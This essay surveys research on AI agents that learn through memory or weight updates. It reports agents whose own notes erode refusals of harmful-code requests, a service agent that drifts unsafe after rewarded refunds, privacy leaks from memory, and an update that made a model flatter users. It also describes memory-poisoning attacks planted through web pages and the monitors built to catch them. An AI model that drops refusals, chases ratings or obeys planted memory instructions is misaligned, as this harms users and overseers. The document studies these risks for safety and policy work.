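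These were mostly small models, and their self-training included no examples of refusing harmful requests. A developer could mix in such examples, which is a form of replay, but would have to know which behaviours to protect. That may be hard to predict, since the training on twenty invented facts described earlier damaged unrelated abilities.

### Safety with more notes

An agent's own notes can also weaken its refusals. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, work through a set of programming tasks three times and write down strategies. Without notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its strategies in context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. The baseline was no notes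 rather than neutral text of the same length, so part of the drop might come from filling the context with any programming material.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had stored a user's preferences, such as impatience or a wish to save money. The agents had to choose settings for a software tool in situations where those preferences didn't apply. Across eight models, the settings got worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the stored memories were neutral. The researchers had repeatedly refined the 105 scenarios as a stress test, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use.

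One of Shao and colleagues' simulations closely resembles the complaints example. In it, a service agent with fixed weights learned from 100 rounds of customer interactions, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. One simulation with ten questions isn't enough evidence that such changes are usually sudden, but it is a reason not to rely on last month's good test result.

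Testing whether memory itself causes harm requires separating its effects from those of changes in the work. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron as the energy company approached collapse. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an assistant with no memory.

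The researchers saved copies of an assistant's memory after every 200 interactions in simulated offices, where nobody was attacking the system, and asked each copy the same 40 questions. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the unsafe content came from the memory and the assistant answered safely without it. With memory designs that searched widely through old material, the violation rate reached roughly 30–50% as the history grew. With a design that kept only recent exchanges, it often stayed at 10–20%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble in a trial run. Randomly chosen questions produced lower rates but the same upward trend.

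### Which is easier to inspect and repair

A bad lesson is easier to trace and remove from notes than from weights. The retailer could search for notes about refunds, delete the wrong one and keep the rest. It could also run the model without notes to see whether the problem disappears. It can't search weights this way, so it has to find bad lessons by testing the model's behaviour. It can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in about 24 hours, but it then loses everything useful the model has learned since.

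But someone who can read a note may still be unable to predict its effect. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, two emails concerned severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The assistant summarised these in its memory as payments of £15,000–£25,000 for European staff, which a manager checking the notes could easily have approved. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

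Software can help with the checking. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the question and the retrieved notes before the model answers, and it caught 97–98% of violations. Its overall scores imply that around half of its alarms were false. That would be tolerable if an alarm only made the assistant answer without its notes, but it would take up a lot of time if a person had to review each alarm.

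Attackers can also exploit an agent's notes. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), an attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory through a web page that the agent reads, and the instructions may stay dormant until a later session. Safety filters that examine only individual prompts and answers largely miss these attacks. Weight updates have a similar weakness if users can influence the training data, and the firm can't find instructions planted this way by reading a file.

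### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but they apply only to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, education and medical devices. They probably wouldn't cover a retailer's complaints model.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, to check that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 43*, which doesn't yet include amendments from July 2026, makes an exception for systems that learn after release. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's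 biased outputs influence its later inputs.

The exception doesn't mention weights. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That could plausibly include an agent that changes its behaviour by writing notes.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, says that learning must stay within the limits set by the original risk assessment. Changes are always measured against that assessment, so small ones should in principle add up. But the provider has some choice in how broadly to define the limits. CERRE gives the example of an employer that retrains its hiring software on each year's applications, which may slightly change the software's accuracy for different demographic groups. It is unclear whether this is routine maintenance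 or a substantial modification, and the Commission is still preparing guidelines.

An approved update can also cause problems in systems that depend on the updated one. In another of CERRE's examples, an update makes a hospital's risk-scoring system more accurate for elderly patients. A separate system that uses those scores to decide when to warn nurses may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it.

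None of these duties applies yet. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). They postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as employment and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products (the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

### What developers check when they change a model

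Developers' own safety frameworks concentrate on severe dangers. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said that it checks models that might be at the frontier for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (it referred readers to its Preparedness Framework for details). An update that makes a model flatter people could pass all those checks. OpenAI's other safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, while it used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and concluded that no launch is small.

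These commitments depend on there being a launch to block. If an agent learned from each conversation, its developer would have to monitor it continuously or limit what it could learn between tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) is a step toward this kind of oversight, because its tests include agents that store their successes in memory and build new tools as they work.

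### Doing without continual learning

In a February 2026 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei suggested a more drastic option, not giving AI continual learning, as a possible way to make it safe. He said that a deployed agent's weights are fixed, so it is like the same person everywhere and its alignment (how well its aims match what people intended) stays constant. He said continual learning would introduce new alignment problems, and he doubted that it was necessary. He remained sceptical of international treaties, but thought a limit of this kind "doesn't seem dead on arrival".

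The proposal only makes sense if most of the benefits are available without continual learning. This is plausible for many jobs, as long as the model can keep notes. But Shao and colleagues' coding agent came to refuse far fewer harmful requests even though its weights didn't change, so an agent's alignment is less constant than Amodei's comparison implies. Limiting only changes to weights would leave the problems with notes, but limiting notes as well would take away what a frozen model needs to do those jobs.

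A limit on weights is easier to define. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if any weight does, and later check that the developer's servers are running the same file. The inspector would also need to check that no server was adding an adapter or sending some customers to a different model. A developer could still release a new model every few hours, so the rule would need to require a minimum interval between releases or a full set of tests before each one, which would limit the speed of learning but not forbid it.

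Learning after release would make a treaty on AI training harder to verify. Pretraining a leading model takes an enormous data centre, but training a small adapter takes so little computing power that outsiders would hardly notice it. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also keep training it.

Whether competitors would keep to the limit depends largely on how much they would lose by it. If notes and regular new releases provide nearly all the benefits of learning in the weights, competitors lose little. If learning in the weights turns out to be much better, a company that ignores the limit gains a large advantage, just when the limit matters most. Cursor already has two products that learn from users' behaviour, and judging by what Amodei told Patel about a model that learns on the job, his own company isn't waiting for an agreement.

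### An early warning

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, thinks weak continual learning might usefully alert the world before the most dangerous systems arrive. He argues that pretraining gives models broad but shallow intelligence, while reinforcement learning gives them deep, creative skill in narrow areas that developers choose by hand. Early continual learning may help a model adapt to a particular job only at the shallow level. Such models could still replace many workers, and the public and politicians would then pay more attention to AI. But early continual learning wouldn't by itself give models the deep skill in everything that Nesov considers necessary for the greatest dangers.

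He limits this claim to roughly 2026–2028, after which more computing power may make new methods practical. The claim also wouldn't hold if models could set up their own reinforcement learning and add deep skills whenever they needed them. This exception matters because automating such training is an obvious thing for AI companies to try. One reader objected that even ordinary continual learning might let AI do much longer tasks alone, which would make it more dangerous.

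Another reader doubted that the public would notice the difference. He described a professor who, in February 2024, offered students extra credit for telling ChatGPT that he was the world's leading expert in his field, in the belief that these corrections were teaching the model for everyone. People who already think chatbots learn from them may not be alarmed when chatbots start doing so. Large job losses would be harder to miss, but a third reader expected most of the resulting political effort to go into protecting jobs, with little left for preventing catastrophes. Nesov himself says it's unclear what politicians would do with the attention.
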